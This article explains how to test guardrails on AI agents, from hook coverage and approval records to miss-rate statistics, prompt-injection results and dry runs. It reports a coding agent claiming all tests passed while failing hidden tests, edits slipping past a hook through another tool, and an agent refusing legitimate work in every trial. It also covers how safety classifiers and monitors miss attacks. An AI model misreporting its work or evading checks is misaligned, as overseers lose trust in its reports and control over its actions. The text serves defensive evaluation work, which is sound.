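A log of verdicts doesn't include actions that never reached the check. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes adding a hook to limit which files an agent could edit. The agent made the two requested edits and the project's test passed, but neither edit went through the hook, because Eisele had attached it to one editing tool and the agent used another. When he extended the hook to the other tool, it blocked permitted edits because their details arrived in an unexpected format. Testing with a harmless request exposed both faults.

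The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence either. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested coding agents with a one-page file of rules and scored them from records the agents couldn't change. In 11 of 36 steps with the file, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI reported that all tests passed because the tests it had written did pass, but it failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests.

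The paying team should therefore compare its ledger with the bank's own record after every test. It can use a test account and small amounts:

| Test | Expected observation |
|---|---|
| Propose an ordinary payment of 4 credits to the printer | The bank makes one payment of 4 credits to the right account, and the ledger's total rises by 4 |
| Attempt a forbidden payment by every route in the inventory | The bank makes no payment, and a log names the component that refused each attempt |
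| Change the amount in an approval record from 1 credit to 4 | The bank makes no payment, and the unaltered record still releases 1 credit, once |
| Present a verdict after its expiry time | The bank makes no payment until the decision point issues a new verdict |
| With 9 credits spent, have two agents propose 1 credit each at the same moment | The bank makes one payment, and the day's total is 10 |
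| Stop the detector and propose an ordinary payment | The software holds the payment, the log records that no verdict arrived, and a late "allow" releases nothing |

The last row assumes that the team has chosen to hold payments when the detector returns no result. A team that chose to fail open would expect the payment to go out and the log to record that it was unchecked.

The team should repeat the simultaneous-payments test hundreds of times with slightly different timing, because the fault may appear only when the two requests arrive in a particular order. The MasuGate experiments did this on a larger scale with competing transfers.

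For each refusal, the team should also run a control by repeating the attempt on the test account with the check switched off. The payment should then go through. If it fails again, something else, perhaps an expired password, stopped it, and the test doesn't show whether the check works. In Dhuri's runs without an enforcement gate, 7 forbidden requests reached the test service, which refused 3 of them itself. Behind the gate, agents attempted something forbidden in only 5 of 90 steps. The gate blocked every attempt, but the other 85 steps didn't test whether it could.

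### A miss rate from 52 cases

The acceptance test shows whether the parts work together, but v has to be estimated from many examples. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode was measured on 52 real overeager actions. If the classifier missed 9 of them, the observed rate is p = 9/52 = 0.173, and another 52 actions would probably have given a different figure.

A 95% confidence interval is a range for the underlying rate, computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With n = 52 and z = 1.96, it is:

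- (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 9.4% to 29.7%, so the classifier may miss fewer than one in ten such actions or nearly one in three.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 7% to 28%. It relies on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred cases. In simulations with 50 cases in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while a standard interval based on a similar approximation did so only 88% of the time.

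The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic took its cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample has no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked. Collecting more cases the same way wouldn't correct this, though it would narrow the interval. Getting to about 3 percentage points either side would take around 600 cases.

### No successes in 720 attempts

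The company Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the evaluation and published the results, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

No successes doesn't mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is u, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

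- u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general form, which allows any error level in place of the 5%. For 720 attempts, u is about 0.4%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses the approximation 3/n to plan experiments. To show that a rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

But ten runs of one scenario aren't necessarily ten independent attempts. If a model resists a particular attack once, it may resist it every time. Write ρ for the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The 720 runs are then worth about 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones:

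| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | About 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (always the same result) | 72 | 4.1% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a standard correction as a "sliding scale" between these extremes. Here the data can't show where ρ falls on that scale because every run had the same result, so it is best to report both ends. Ding, Tong and colleagues do this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026). They checked whether grading code without a network connection caused correct solutions to fail. None of 59 solutions failed, which gives an upper bound of 4.95% on the failure rate if the solutions are independent. But they came from only 25 tasks, and the upper bound on the share of tasks with a failure is 11.29%.

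Running each scenario a hundred times would do little to reduce this uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that extra runs bring diminishing returns, especially when there are already many test cases. A team with a fixed budget would usually learn more from new scenarios.

Even if each attempt has only a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who sends 200 independent invoices has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks with several steps. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. Under the paper's assumptions, these results are enough to show that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if it keeps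 its progress.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found and says works 80% of the time. Published defences often have the same limitation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds that the proposed isolation and access-control defences hadn't been tested against bypasses already known to defeat most real lists of forbidden commands.

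### Measuring the check apart from the model

The Trajectory Labs result is even weaker as evidence about auto mode itself. Without auto mode or any other permission check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. If this average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Assuming independent attempts, a check that did nothing would then have had roughly a 14% chance of producing the same clean result. The evaluation is still decent evidence that these models resist these attacks.

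Codex did worse overall, but the evaluation provides better evidence that its check works. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on, so the reviewer apparently prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Comparing only the final figures, zero and 5.83%, shows little about which check works better.

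When a model resists fewer attacks, more of them reach the check. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six coding agents on the same model, GLM-5.2, and switched one security mechanism at a time on or off. They measured attacks by their effects, such as changed files, database entries and data received by the attacker's server. Of the harmful effects they looked for, 29.2% occurred when a second model reviewed permission requests, compared with 95.6% when the agents skipped approval.

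The choice of model can matter more than the check. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two models without any approval step on tasks where careless work causes harm. One caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and the other in 52.7%. The first model caused harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode, but it also ran in Claude Code instead of the benchmark's own software, so auto mode's classifier may not account for all of the improvement. To isolate the check's effect, a team should vary the check while keeping the model, software and tasks the same. It can also feed dangerous calls directly to the check, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model would make those calls itself.

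### Testing with harmless work

A check that refuses everything passes every security test. When Zhu and colleagues marked project folders as untrusted, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, refused to start in all 40 trials. Across five agents, this setting appeared to reduce the rate of harmful effects from 75.3% to 40.3%, but without Gemini CLI the reduction was only from 75.8% to 50.4%. Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks aimed at it, but the share of legitimate task requirements that the agents met fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because some requirements needed the network.

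The most informative harmless tests closely resemble the dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues gave each of 102 dangerous tasks a *safe twin*, which has the same request, command and files, but the program the command runs is harmless. A language model that read the whole conversation blocked many of the dangerous commands, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it was reacting to how the tasks looked. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment and gives the model a report of its effects. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

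The paying team can make pairs of test invoices from real ones. In one pair, the first invoice is for 4 credits to the printer's listed account, and the second is identical except for the account number. If the check works, the first should be paid and the second refused.

### Dry runs

During a dry run, which logs verdicts without enforcing them, the team's existing controls should stay in force. The software should log a missing verdict separately from an "allow", and record the payment's identifier with each verdict so the team can later compare the verdict with what happened to the payment.

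Xu made this kind of comparison for 13 checks before deciding which could block a release. Only two clearly distinguished broken programs from acceptable ones. Three others raised an alarm for at least 96% of both, so enforcing any of them would have blocked nearly everything. Another three never raised an alarm. One detector built to find blank screens missed all 90 that people had labelled as blank.

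A dry run is much better at revealing wrong blocks than misses. If 1 invoice in 100 is fraudulent, a month with 300 invoices contains about 3 frauds, too few to estimate a miss rate. The agent also continues after a verdict that would have stopped it, so it may then act differently than it would after a real refusal. And a dry run can't test enforcement, because nothing gets blocked. The team should therefore run the acceptance test after switching enforcement on, starting with a small share of payments.

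### Testing again after a change

Test results apply to one combination of model, agent software, detector, rules and tools. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Codex's reviewer shortly before Anthropic published its comparison, which could change the results. Changing one component can also force a change in another. *Permission Denied* (2026) used one version of Claude Code for every test except those of the newer Claude Opus 5, which that version couldn't run. It tested that model with a later version and recorded the exception.

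The settings may not show what actually ran. Dhuri asked Gemini CLI for one model, but in 62 steps its records listed two, so the team should log the version numbers recorded during the run.

The acceptance test is short enough to automate and run after every change, including a new tool, an edited rule or an update to the bank's interface. Estimating the miss rate takes longer, so the team can save it for changes to the detector, its inputs or its threshold. A new agent model also needs a new dry run, even if the check hasn't changed, because the model may propose different actions, word them differently or respond differently to refusals.
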